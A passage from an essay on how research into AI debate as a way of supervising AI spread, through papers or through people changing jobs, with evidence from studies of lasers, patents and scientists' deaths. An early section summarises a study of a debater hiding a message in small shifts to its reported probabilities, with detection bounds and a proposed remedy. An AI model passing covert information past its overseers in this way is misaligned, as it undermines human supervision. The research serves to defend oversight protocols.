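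This group had closer ties to the founding team than Kovařík and Carey did. Angelica Chen had co-written NYU's single-turn debate study, and Hazan worked partly for Google, which also employed Irving at the time. Neither tie is the same as working on Irving's team, and the group drew its question more from its own field, the theory of learning in repeated games, than from the complexity proofs.

Holland and colleagues look like the most independent of the three groups. They work at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and did the project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, using government funding. They mention none of the originators in their acknowledgements, but they worked directly on doubly-efficient debate, so their paper is a good example of theory spreading through publication.

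They ask what else a debater can do while still giving the right answer. Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and Alice proves it, but she chooses her evidence so that the judge also concludes that poor maintenance was to blame. Bob had no reason to object, because nobody asked about the cause.

In the formal version, Alice shifts every probability she reports by a small amount $\Delta$, up or down depending on the hidden message. As long as $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, her chance of winning hardly changes. The information she passes on over $T$ steps grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ until the judge could work out the whole message. With $d = 150$, the limit on $\Delta$ is 1/2,400, so she would need about six million steps to pass on much information. Debates today are far shorter than that, though the same proof does assume very long computations.

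As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob complain about a steady bias over the last $W$ steps, even if no single step is bad enough to dispute. This catches shifts of at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$. Catching a shift of $1/(16d)$ requires $W = 256$, so the judge would have to check 256 steps instead of one, which loses part of the protocol's appeal.

The paper identifies a gap in the earlier theory, which guaranteed only the verdict. But its measure is rather blunt, because it counts how much a transcript reveals about the hidden question, whether or not this misleads anyone. If poor maintenance really did damage the bridge, a judge might be glad to learn it. Holland and colleagues mention a different measure, based on how far the judge's beliefs move towards a target, but they don't develop it.

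### People, money or taste

Irving's line produced more theory of debate than these outside groups, though paper counts are a crude measure. The outside groups wrote one paper each, on three different questions, while the results in Irving's line built on each other. Barnes and her colleagues found a problem in 2019, and Irving was still working on it with other people six years later.

Money doesn't explain much of this. A proof requires little more than time, which academics have. All five results in the table came before the Resolution grant, and four came before AISI announced its fund. OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI paid good salaries to people who were free to work on debate for years, which may have helped them persist. But the big labs had far more money than anyone else and, according to Irving, still do hardly any theory. He thinks this is because they have learned from decades of machine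 learning that experiments work.

Access to the right people matters more, since Irving is an author of everything in the table. But this suggests that Irving himself was important more than that his moves were. He wrote both of the later protocol papers with colleagues who were at DeepMind, and they would probably have written something similar if he had stayed there. His move to AISI probably did lead to the safety case, since all his co-authors on it worked at AISI, a government institute whose job was to advise on whether AI systems are safe. The move also brought in new people such as Pfau and Simon Marshall, who co-wrote the work on query complexity.

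The remaining explanation is researchers' taste in which problems are worth years of work. The OpenAI team tried the hidden-text design in 2019 and dropped it in favour of physics, partly because they wanted concepts that would confuse the judge. The physics debates led them to the obfuscated-argument problem, while other groups later used hidden texts to get positive results. Most of the evidence that debate can help people comes from those hidden-text experiments. If OpenAI had not run the physics debates, though, theorists might have gone on proving things about debaters who can find every mistake.

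The originators are a useful comparison because they all had the idea from the start. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei already disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about how models would behave as they grew. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well. Irving expected things to change once models became better than people, when no existing data would show what they would do. Someone who agrees with Amodei has much less reason to spend years on proofs about superhuman debaters. Amodei went on to run a company with enormous resources, but it did not specialise in this kind of theory.

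So taste and persistence seem to explain the lead better than money or proximity. It is less clear whether this kind of taste spreads only when people move. The physics team published its failures, and any complexity theorist could have read them in 2020. Holland and colleagues needed only the published protocol to find a new problem with it. But Irving was present when his team found obfuscated arguments, and he says it still took him years to understand them. A reader with only the write-up might have taken longer or moved on to something else.

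## How separate the outside groups were, and what they passed on

The outside groups' work shows how well debate research spreads through papers alone only if those groups learned about it solely from publications, and some of them knew the founding team personally. Some of these ties are easy to check because researchers list their employers on their papers, thank the people who advised them and name their funders. No member of the founding team is an author of the main outside experiments, but the two best-known experiments had closer ties to the team than the author lists suggest.

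### Four grades of separation

Contact can mean anything from writing a paper together to commenting on a draft. The papers fall into four grades:

- co-written, if an originator is one of the authors;
- shared staff, if no originator is an author but at least one author works for an organisation that an originator leads;
- advised, if the authors share no such employer but thank an originator for help;
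- no recorded contact, if neither the employers nor the acknowledgements show a link.

A paper that fits more than one of these descriptions goes in the grade closest to the originators. Beth Barnes counts as an originator because she ran the physics debates at OpenAI with Irving and Christiano.

Ilan Newman of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers worked with Irving on the 2026 paper about how much of a debate a judge has to read. Papers like this show that outsiders can contribute, but not what they would have done without him. The table covers five experiments from papers that no originator co-wrote.

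| Paper | Authors at an originator's organisation | Originators thanked | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | 1 of 7 (Anthropic) | Irving, Christiano, Barnes | Shared staff |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 4 of 10 (Anthropic) | Barnes | Shared staff |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | 0 of 3 | None | No recorded contact |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | 0 of 14 | None | No recorded contact |
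| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 0 of 17 | None | No recorded contact |

None of the five is graded "advised", because both groups that thank an originator also had an author at Anthropic, which Amodei runs. With so few papers, this could be chance, but the field is small, and someone who works with one debate researcher will probably meet the others.

### Comments on a draft

Michael and colleagues did their study at NYU, and all seven authors listed the university as an affiliation. David Rein also listed the AI company Cohere, and Samuel Bowman listed Anthropic. Bowman helped design the experiment and write the paper, and he is the only person credited with the funding. So the shared-staff label reflects a real contribution, and the experiment might not have happened without him.

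The experiment didn't necessarily come from Anthropic. Bowman had already worked on both of NYU's 2022 debate studies, and people at NYU had run a related experiment in 2019, before Anthropic existed. His contribution seems to have depended mainly on his position at the university. The clearest candidate for something he brought from Anthropic is sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts can get closer to experts' answers. He had used it in his 2022 paper with Amodei and others, but the idea came from a 2021 post by Ajeya Cotra, and both the paper and the post were public.

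The team also thanks Irving, Christiano and Barnes for feedback on the draft. These names include two of the three people who proposed debate, but the timing weakens this as evidence of influence. The team ran pilots in the autumn of 2022, collected its debates between February and August 2023, and released the paper that November. Anyone who commented on a draft with results in it was probably too late to change the rules, the participants or the baseline.

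The comments could still have changed how the team interpreted its results. For example, Michael and colleagues are careful when explaining why they saw so few obfuscated arguments, a problem Barnes and her colleagues had discovered. The originators may also have given earlier advice that nobody recorded. But on the available evidence, the experiment would have been much the same without their comments.

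### Discussions over several years

Khan and colleagues' paper had more authors at Anthropic. Ansh Radhakrishnan and Bowman listed only Anthropic as an affiliation, Kshitij Sachan also listed Redwood Research, and Ethan Perez also listed FAR AI. The other six authors came from University College London, the speech-recognition company Speechmatics and the mentoring programme MATS.

Khan and colleagues report that Khan led the project, John Hughes ran the experiments with language models, and Dan Valentine ran those with people. Sachan worked on the infrastructure, while Radhakrishnan, Bowman and Perez were among the advisers. Perez also contributed "a tremendous amount of experiment ideas". Anthropic provided money and access to its models. So the group knew the originators' organisations through more than their papers.

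However, there is no sign that Amodei himself was involved. A company whose leader co-wrote the debate proposal may be more willing to let its staff work on debate, but Perez had already led the 2019 experiment at NYU, so he probably brought his interest in debate to Anthropic rather than acquiring it there. Working for an originator's company is therefore poor evidence that someone learned from the originator.

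The acknowledgement of Barnes is more informative. Khan thanks her, along with Nat McAleese and Richard Ngo, for "many formative discussions over the years". Years of conversation are more likely than comments on a finished draft to affect what someone chooses to study and which experiments seem worth doing. That kind of taste seemed to explain why Irving's line produced more theory. Khan's remark is the best evidence in these papers that it reached an outside group through personal contact, though the remark is only one line and doesn't say what they discussed.

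Michael's team thanks three of debate's originators and Khan thanks only one, but Khan's contact with that one probably mattered more because it came earlier and lasted longer.

The two teams were also in touch with each other. Khan's team thanks Michael and Rein for technical advice, Michael's team thanks Khan, Hughes and Valentine for comments on its draft, and Bowman is an author of both papers. Their results agree closely, including on the most common reasons for judges' mistakes, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had had no contact.

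### Papers that thank no originator

Arnesen, Rein and Michael all listed NYU as their affiliation in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They thanked none of the originators, but they did thank Radhakrishnan, who had trained debaters at Anthropic, and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, where Irving used to lead a team. Two of the three had also received comments from Irving, Christiano and Barnes on the previous paper less than a year earlier. The paper is graded "no recorded contact" only because the grades apply to papers, even though its authors had plainly had contact with the founding team.

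Rahman and colleagues have the same problem to a lesser degree. Neither of the two people they thank for early discussions is an originator, but Michael is one of the fourteen authors. So is Shi Feng of George Washington University, who later mentored the Wells team's training experiment with Jacob Pfau of AISI. Most of the others worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, or other universities, and nothing connects them with the founding team.

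*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is the most likely of the five papers to have come from a group that had no contact with the originators. Its seventeen authors worked at institutions in Argentina, Italy, Spain and France, and none listed an employer connected with an originator. They thank a Brazilian AI governance research centre, the Kairos Pathfinder grant programme, and Zurich AI Safety, which gave them a prize.

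But these are all sources of support. The team thanks nobody for scientific advice, though with seventeen members it probably received some. Rahman's acknowledgements are slightly better evidence, because that team names the people it talked to and could easily have included Irving.

Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako listed Palaestra Research as their affiliation, and their co-author Naman Goyal listed himself as independent. They therefore shared no staff with an originator's organisation, though their affiliations don't show whether anyone advised them. The Australian researchers who studied doubly-efficient debate and the two Harvard researchers who trained small models on prover-estimator debate also seem to have worked from published theory.

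A name missing from a paper's acknowledgements is weak evidence that the group worked separately. For example, a helpful conversation may have taken place at a conference years before, or the authors may have forgotten it. An originator may also have reviewed the paper anonymously. A name that does appear is only moderately good evidence of influence, because authors sometimes thank a well-known person who only glanced at a draft.

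The groups with the closest ties to the founding team published in 2023 and 2024, while those with the fewest signs of contact mostly published in 2026. Contact with the team may have given some groups a head start, but language models also became much better and cheaper over those years, and a larger literature made debate easier to take up without personal contacts. The dates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

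### Money and access to models

All five teams received free or subsidised use of commercial models. OpenAI supported the teams led by Michael, Khan, Arnesen and Rahman, and Anthropic also supported Khan's. Carro's team received credit to use Anthropic's models through the prize from Zurich. Companies give credits to many researchers, so receiving them is weak evidence of personal contact. However, the outside groups did depend on a few companies for the systems they studied.

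The funding sources overlap less, but they aren't independent of the founding team's circle either. Bowman's funding for the 2023 NYU study came from Eric and Wendy Schmidt and from Open Philanthropy, and the same two sources supported Arnesen's work. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has become the main funder of Irving's organisation, Resolution. NYU also had money from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency.

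A paper about AI safety is much easier to act on when a funder already cares about the subject. Without such a funder, a lab might have read the 2018 proposal with interest and still done nothing. The NYU studies therefore show what publication can achieve when such a funder is available, but they don't show that publication alone is enough.

Money from the founding team's main backers wasn't essential, at least by 2025. Rahman's team got part of its funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and Carro's team found support far from the field's usual centres.

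### Questions, baselines and code

Whatever their ties to the originators, the outside groups made a lot of things that others went on to use.

| What they made | Who made it | Who used it later |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY questions | NYU | Anthropic, Khan's team, Google DeepMind, Guan and Hou |
| GPQA science questions | NYU | Google DeepMind |
| Consultancy | Michael and colleagues | Khan's, Arnesen's, Rahman's and Carro's teams, Google DeepMind |
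| Debate transcripts and human verdicts | Michael's and Khan's teams | Arnesen and colleagues |
| Instructions for debaters | Khan and colleagues | Arnesen's team |
| Code for training debaters | Arnesen's team | Elasky and colleagues |

Reusing transcripts can save a lot of work. Michael's team needed almost a year to get from its first pilots to its final results. Khan's team collected 6,476 human judgements, which took the judges more than a thousand hours, or more than $35,000 in wages at $35 an hour. Arnesen's team used verdicts from both projects to train its judge, and transcripts from both to teach a small model how to debate. The team could therefore start training debaters without first recruiting and paying people to produce hundreds of examples.

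Personal contact probably made this easier, since Michael and Rein had worked on the first project and the team knew the people behind the second. The NYU code is a clearer example of work spreading through publication, because Elasky and Nakasako extended it without having helped write it or sharing an employer with the people who did.

Some of these datasets and methods also went back into the founding team's line of research. Google DeepMind's 2024 study of nine tasks used QuALITY, adopted consultancy as a baseline and rated debaters by how often they won, much as Khan's team had done. It also used GPQA, and five of the people who built that dataset, including Rein, Michael and Bowman, also co-wrote the 2023 NYU debate study.

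The most interesting case is the hidden-text design, which OpenAI's researchers dropped in favour of physics in 2019. Researchers at NYU took it much further, and DeepMind used it for three of its nine tasks in 2024. If everyone working on debate had shared the OpenAI team's view of which experiments were worth running, DeepMind would have had much less to build on.

The origin of an idea isn't always clear. OpenAI's physics team had already planned a baseline close to consultancy. Michael's team cites the OpenAI write-up but presents consultancy as a model of RLHF going badly, and its version lets the judge ask questions. The team may have borrowed the idea or come up with it independently, since it is an obvious control for a debate.

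Checked quotes have a similar history. Khan's team compares its quote checker to the one in Radhakrishnan's experiment at Anthropic, and the NYU software also certified quotes. Irving had already co-written *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* in 2022. But Michael and colleagues don't cite that paper, and anyone who hides a story from a judge will soon notice that debaters can make up what it says, so the two lines of research may well have arrived at quote checking separately.

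The outside groups also drew on other fields. Michael and colleagues compare debate with courts in which opposing lawyers present the case, and borrow a list of ways this can fail from legal scholars. One side may have more money or a more skilful lawyer, and either side may hide evidence until the trial. The researchers point out that two copies of one model have equal skill and access to the evidence, which removes some of these problems. They can't say whether hearing two slanted versions of the facts leads a judge to the truth. A court can instead appoint a neutral investigator, but the AI equivalent would be a system that reliably seeks the truth, which is what debate is supposed to help produce.

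### Asking social scientists for help

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in the online journal Distill in 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell argued that methods like debate depend on how well people judge arguments, and that finding this out requires careful experiments with people. In effect, they were trying to spread the research programme by asking social scientists to take on part of the work listed in the 2018 proposal, rather than by changing employers or publishing a result.

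Later teams did use the article. Michael's team relied on it to describe the questions future debates should use, which need a known answer, a tempting wrong answer, and a full argument for the truth that is too long to fit in the debate. They also followed it in listing biased judges as a problem that still needed study.

Rahman and colleagues used it more directly. When they chose claims about COVID-19, they had GPT-4o check each one against six of nine criteria for a good test question, which they credit to Irving and Askell and one other source. The six were that:

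- a false version would sound plausible;
- the claim would let them test the effect of earlier beliefs;
- reliable sources could settle it;
- its wording didn't give the answer away;
- it resembled questions that experts really face;
- its truth wouldn't change quickly with time.

The researchers then went through the remaining claims by hand.

This is a fairly clear example of a paper shaping an experiment by people who didn't work with its author. But it took six years, and most of those who responded were computer scientists. A request for help has little effect if nobody in the other profession reads it, or if answering it doesn't help their careers.

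A later request seems to have got results faster. In August 2025 Irving posted a list of cognitive science research questions for the Alignment Project, the fund run by AISI, and suggested using several judges instead of one. Carro and colleagues cite the post and had results from human and AI panels the following year. Several of their institutions, including the Paris Brain Institute, study the brain, so their study did involve people from outside machine learning.

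Their results also went beyond what the post had asked for. When panels of seven different AI judges discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels made of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. This suggests adding judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes, although the researchers had also given the varied panels different personalities.

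The team doesn't list AISI's fund among its funding sources, so the published suggestion may have been enough by itself. They might also have tried panels anyway, since they draw heavily on the large, older literature on the wisdom of crowds.

### Multi-agent debate

Searching for papers on AI debate overstates the spread of the 2018 proposal because the results include work on a different method. Yilun Du and colleagues published *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* in 2023, and many later papers use "debate" in the same sense. Elasky and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate method. It uses discussion and majority voting among several models to get better answers, while the 2018 proposal tries to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system.

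Suppose three copies of a model calculate the cost of a building project and get £84,000, £84,000 and £96,000. They read each other's working, the third finds it counted the roof twice, and all three agree on £84,000. This is useful if the first two were right. No copy had to defend a wrong answer or stood to gain by exposing one, and no weaker supervisor had to decide which copy was right.

Suppose the third copy was right and the other two had both left out the foundations. It might still switch to their answer because it is outnumbered. Debate in the 2018 sense is meant to prevent this by rewarding a model for keeping its answer and showing the judge what the others left out.

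Carro and colleagues measured a similar effect among AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two after reading a debate changed its answer in 25.1% of discussions, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion can therefore produce agreement without improving accuracy, though the researchers had told each judge what to believe at the start, so these numbers may not apply to models that form their own views.

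Ideas from one method can still be useful for the other, and a paper on one may cite the other, but the shared name isn't evidence that the 2018 proposal inspired the work. The same is true of Project Debater, a system that competed with people in formal debates before an audience. Michael and colleagues also distinguish it from debate as a way of supervising AI.

### Which route got there first

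The table gives the first result of each kind from the originators' line and from the outside groups.

| Kind of result | Originators' line | Outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2018, the original proposal | 2019, Kovařík and Carey |
| Programs that choose evidence for a judge | 2018, the digit game | 2019, Perez and colleagues |
| Organised debates between people | 2019, physics debates at OpenAI | 2022, Parrish and colleagues |
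| Language models arguing in prose | July 2024, Google DeepMind | November 2023, Michael and colleagues |
| Training debaters, with an improvement in accuracy | August 2026, Google DeepMind | September 2024, Arnesen and colleagues |

The originators' line of research was the first to produce theory, the simplest experiments and debates between people. The outside groups had language models arguing in prose about eight months before the originators' line did, and got a benefit from training almost two years before it. They were also the first to measure a benefit for human judges, because OpenAI's physics debates had no baseline.

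These dates depend partly on whether Anthropic counts as an outside group. The table lists it as one because there is no sign that Amodei took part in its debate research. Counting it with the originators would move their first prose debates earlier, to 2023, about level with NYU's, because Radhakrishnan was training Claude 2 to debate that year. It would also give the originators the first attempt at training. NYU would still be the first to show a clear benefit from training, which Arnesen and colleagues claim to have done.

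The lead probably came more from differing interests than from speed, since each group tended to be first at the work it was already good at. Irving and his colleagues spent much of this period on theory, while the NYU group had built QuALITY and knew a great deal about testing language models.

The table also can't show that reading papers works as well as having people move between groups, because the two results in its last two rows that an outside group reached first both came from the NYU group. Michael's team shared a member with Anthropic, and Arnesen's co-authors already knew several of the originators. In these experiments, the groups with the least recorded contact mostly extended earlier findings to new subjects or new kinds of judge. That work is valuable, but it is easier once someone else has worked out the method.

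### Where the outside authors went

Publishing can also lead people to move. The employers listed on successive papers show several people from NYU turning up elsewhere.

- Ethan Perez led the 2019 experiment at NYU and was at Anthropic and FAR AI by 2024.
- Samuel Bowman listed both NYU and Anthropic in 2023, and only Anthropic on the 2024 paper with Khan.
- Julian Michael was at NYU until at least September 2024 and at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, by the time of the COVID-19 study in 2025.
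- Jacob Pfau was a doctoral student at NYU when he joined AISI, and later helped to found Resolution.

Of these four, only Pfau joined a team that Irving had built. Perez and Bowman went to Amodei's company, where they helped Khan with the experiment on persuasive debaters. Perez had published on a related problem as an outsider, then joined an originator's organisation and contributed ideas to another group's debate study. Crediting that study entirely to papers or entirely to people would be arbitrary.

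Michael left NYU but kept working on debate. He joined a UCLA-led team as a co-author, and the team used the consultancy baseline he had helped create. They could have taken the baseline from the published paper, as Carro's team did, but Michael could also tell them what had gone wrong at NYU and which details mattered.

None of this shows that debate research got anyone a job. All four had other skills, and AI companies were hiring many people who knew how to evaluate language models, so Perez and Bowman might have gone to Anthropic even if neither had worked on debate.

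## What studies of other sciences show about moving people and publishing papers

The same few people often both wrote the main debate papers and changed jobs, so the debate record can't show whether the papers or the job moves did more to spread the idea. Researchers who study science have found cases in other fields where the effects of the two are easier to separate. Each study has problems, and none is about debate.

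### Copying a laser

Resolution's founders rely heavily on tacit knowledge in their case for moving people. Tacit knowledge is skill that its holder cannot fully write down. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they keep it upright.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

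Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built a laser.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. A person working from the circuit diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram is correct, but it doesn't show that the length of the wire matters.

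Sometimes the experts didn't know what mattered either. One laboratory gave visitors the equations for the curved electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another group filed theirs roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the group that used templates.

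Collins's findings are good evidence that contact matters, but weaker evidence that people need to change jobs. Only four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced involved a long stay at the other laboratory, such as a fellowship or student placement. The rest relied on visits and telephone calls.

Secrecy also makes the failures harder to interpret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. British universities saw each other as rivals, and some answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. So some of the missing knowledge was probably easy to write down, but the people who had it chose not to. Collins admits that a new, experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge.

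Collins later studied a similar case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire, and he attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. A 2014 *Nature* editorial on the same dispute, *A little knowledge*, called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot" and noted the mistrust between the two sides.

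Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, define tacit knowledge as something scientists can gain only through social interaction. By that definition, papers can't pass it on in any field. But the definition doesn't settle how much of the knowledge needed for a particular job is tacit, and Collins's laser study provides evidence on that only for lasers.

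### Hiring an inventor

When a firm hires an inventor, it may start to use ideas it could already have read about in her patents. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) measured this by counting how often firms cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after she arrived. It compared each patent with one from the same year and technology whose inventor had not changed firms. The 2010 working paper gives the hiring firm's average citations per patent per year.

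| Patents | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

Even before the move, firms cited their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the matched ones. They were evidently hiring people whose work already interested them. To avoid crediting the hire with this difference, the researchers compared the changes:

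$$(0.0396 - 0.0140) - (0.0061 - 0.0051) = 0.0246.$$

After adjusting for other differences between patents, Singh and Agrawal estimate the rise at 202% in the working paper and 219% in the published article. The rate roughly triples but remains very low, because a given firm rarely cites a given patent to begin with. An extra 0.0246 citations a year is one more citation per patent about every forty years.

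They also worked out who was responsible for the increase, using a smaller set of more closely matched patents. The recruit accounted for 46% of it, people who had shared a patent with her for 22%, and everyone else at the firm for 32%. Eight years after arriving, she still accounted for more than a third of the citations, although the researchers had expected her share to fall quickly as her colleagues learned from her. Firms seem to gain a person who keeps developing her own ideas, and the rest of the staff seem to pick up fewer of them than one might expect.

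If a firm decides to enter a new area and hires an expert at the same time, its citations to her work may rise for both reasons, and the method can't fully separate them. Patent citations are also an imperfect record of who learned from whom, since patent examiners add many of them. The study also covers only the new firm, so it doesn't measure whether the old firm uses her ideas less after she leaves. If it does, the move may only have shifted work between the two firms.

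Changing institutions may do little for a researcher's own work. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compares professors who moved with others who stayed or had not yet moved. The movers' output was already rising before they left and stayed high afterwards, but the estimated effect of the move on output and citations was close to zero.

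*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) studies a setting closer to that of debate research. It maps how AI staff move between firms and tests whether a firm's place in that network is related to its later performance, after accounting for how many AI workers it has. But a firm's performance depends on much more than its research, and the study doesn't compare hiring people with reading their papers.

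### Losing a leading scientist

Both hiring studies are limited because people choose when to move. Studies of sudden deaths mostly avoid this problem, because the deaths are unrelated to how the research is going. The scientist's papers remain available, so anything her colleagues lose must come from her absence.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) examines what happened to the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The working paper follows 5,267 coauthors at American medical schools and compares them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who hadn't died. The drop was 8% when papers written with the scientist who died were counted and 5% when they were left out, so the coauthors' other work suffered too.

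Most of these coauthors weren't in the middle of a project with the scientist who died. On average, their last joint paper had come out more than nine years before the death. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, which fits the idea that the coauthors gradually ran out of ways to use the scientist's last insights.

Coauthors who worked on similar topics lost the most. The working paper's estimates imply a fall of

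$$1 - e^{-(0.067 + 0.115)} \approx 17\%$$

for the quarter whose own papers were closest in subject to the dead scientist's, and about 6.5% for the rest, although the difference is only just significant. By contrast, coauthors at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. This counts somewhat against Resolution's claim that research moves fastest when people share a building. It isn't decisive, because an institution may have compensated its staff for the loss. Two people may also need to work in the same place at first and then manage perfectly well at a distance.

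A scientist's move to another employer disrupts her old colleagues' work much less than her death would, because she can still answer their emails. The study is therefore better evidence of the value of having a leading researcher in a field than of the value of moving her. If location made little difference to these coauthors, a move might not matter much, as long as she kept working on the same subject.

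The loss to coauthors isn't necessarily a loss to the whole field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a leading scientist died, people who had never worked with that scientist published more in the field. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), a blog post about an earlier version, puts the average increase at 8%. These outsiders' articles were also unusually likely to be highly cited. The researchers suggest that outsiders hesitate to challenge a living leader of the field, so a prominent person may keep some ideas out of a field while spreading others.

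### Cutting off the journals

Cases in which papers disappear but people remain are harder to find, though the First World War comes fairly close. It separated scientists in Britain, France and later the United States from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. International journals arrived very late, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the effects using lists of the world's university scientists and the contents of 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

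After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of research from home. Scientists probably hadn't seen the newer papers, rather than refusing to cite them, because citations to the enemy camp's pre-war papers didn't fall disproportionately.

The researchers then compared scientists who had depended on the best foreign research with those who had depended on research from their own country. For example, American biochemists had relied heavily on research from the other camp, and American biologists hadn't. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The drop in the number of papers was far larger for more productive scientists than for less productive ones. Losing access to the top 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%, so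 a few excellent papers seem to have mattered more than a large number of good ones.

War disrupts research in many other ways, and the researchers checked several. The result held when they left out chemists, who did the most work on weapons, and they found no sign in obituaries that the scientists who relied on foreign research had died at a higher rate.

The larger problem is that the war also cut personal contact. Organisers cancelled international conferences or admitted only one camp, so the 30% can't be the effect of losing papers alone. The loss of journals probably accounted for a large part of it, since journals could reach every scientist in a field and a conference only those who attended, but the study can't show how large a part.

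Comparing this 30% with the 5 to 8% fall after a leading scientist's death doesn't show that papers matter several times as much as people, because the biochemists lost most of their access to new work from several countries, while the coauthors lost one person.

### Lasers and theorems in debate research

The implications of these studies for debate research depend on how much it is like building a laser. This analogy can suggest what to expect, but it isn't evidence about what happened there.

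Trials with human judges look quite similar to the laser case. NYU's took almost a year, and the way a team trains its judges or decides when they may stop could spoil an experiment without anyone noticing why, much as the long wire spoiled the laser. Balancing a training game is similar. For instance, a team that didn't know how much the length of critiques mattered might have left a rule like DeepMind's word limit out of its paper.

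Proofs are different because a reader can check every step on the page, as Holland and colleagues could with doubly-efficient debate. Collins mentions surveys in which theorists say they learn little except from formal publications, but he doubts that people always notice where their ideas come from. He thinks all knowledge is partly tacit, even the ability to use symbols in algebra. In debate theory, the tacit part may be knowing which theorem is worth proving, which a reader can't learn by checking the proof.

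Code and written instructions for models fall in between. A laser built from a diagram may differ from the original in ways nobody thought to mention, but a copied file includes every setting, even those its author didn't know mattered. Experiments that use only language models should therefore spread more easily through publication than experiments with people, if the team releases everything and others can still get the same models.

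With those differences in mind, the four main studies suggest the following predictions.

- If running a debate trial is like building a laser, new groups should struggle until they talk to someone who has run one. A few calls or a visit should often be enough, and advice from someone who has only read about such trials shouldn't help much. Theorists should manage better with papers alone.
- If debate researchers are like inventors, an organisation that hires one should do more debate work. Nearly half of the increase should be the recruit's own, and it should stay that way for years. This applies to both experiments and theory.
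- If they are like eminent life scientists, an originator who left the field would set back former coauthors on the same topic wherever they worked. One who only changed employers would do them much less harm. Some newcomers might find it easier to enter the field after an originator left.
- If debate papers are like the pre-war journals, keeping them secret would have hurt the groups that relied on them most, and the best researchers in particular. A small number of papers would account for most of the loss.

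The first prediction looks too strong, since Carro's team ran a human trial without any recorded contact with the originators. The team could read several detailed accounts of earlier trials, written by people who wanted others to repeat them, whereas Collins's laser builders had mostly been reading papers by people who did not want their work repeated.
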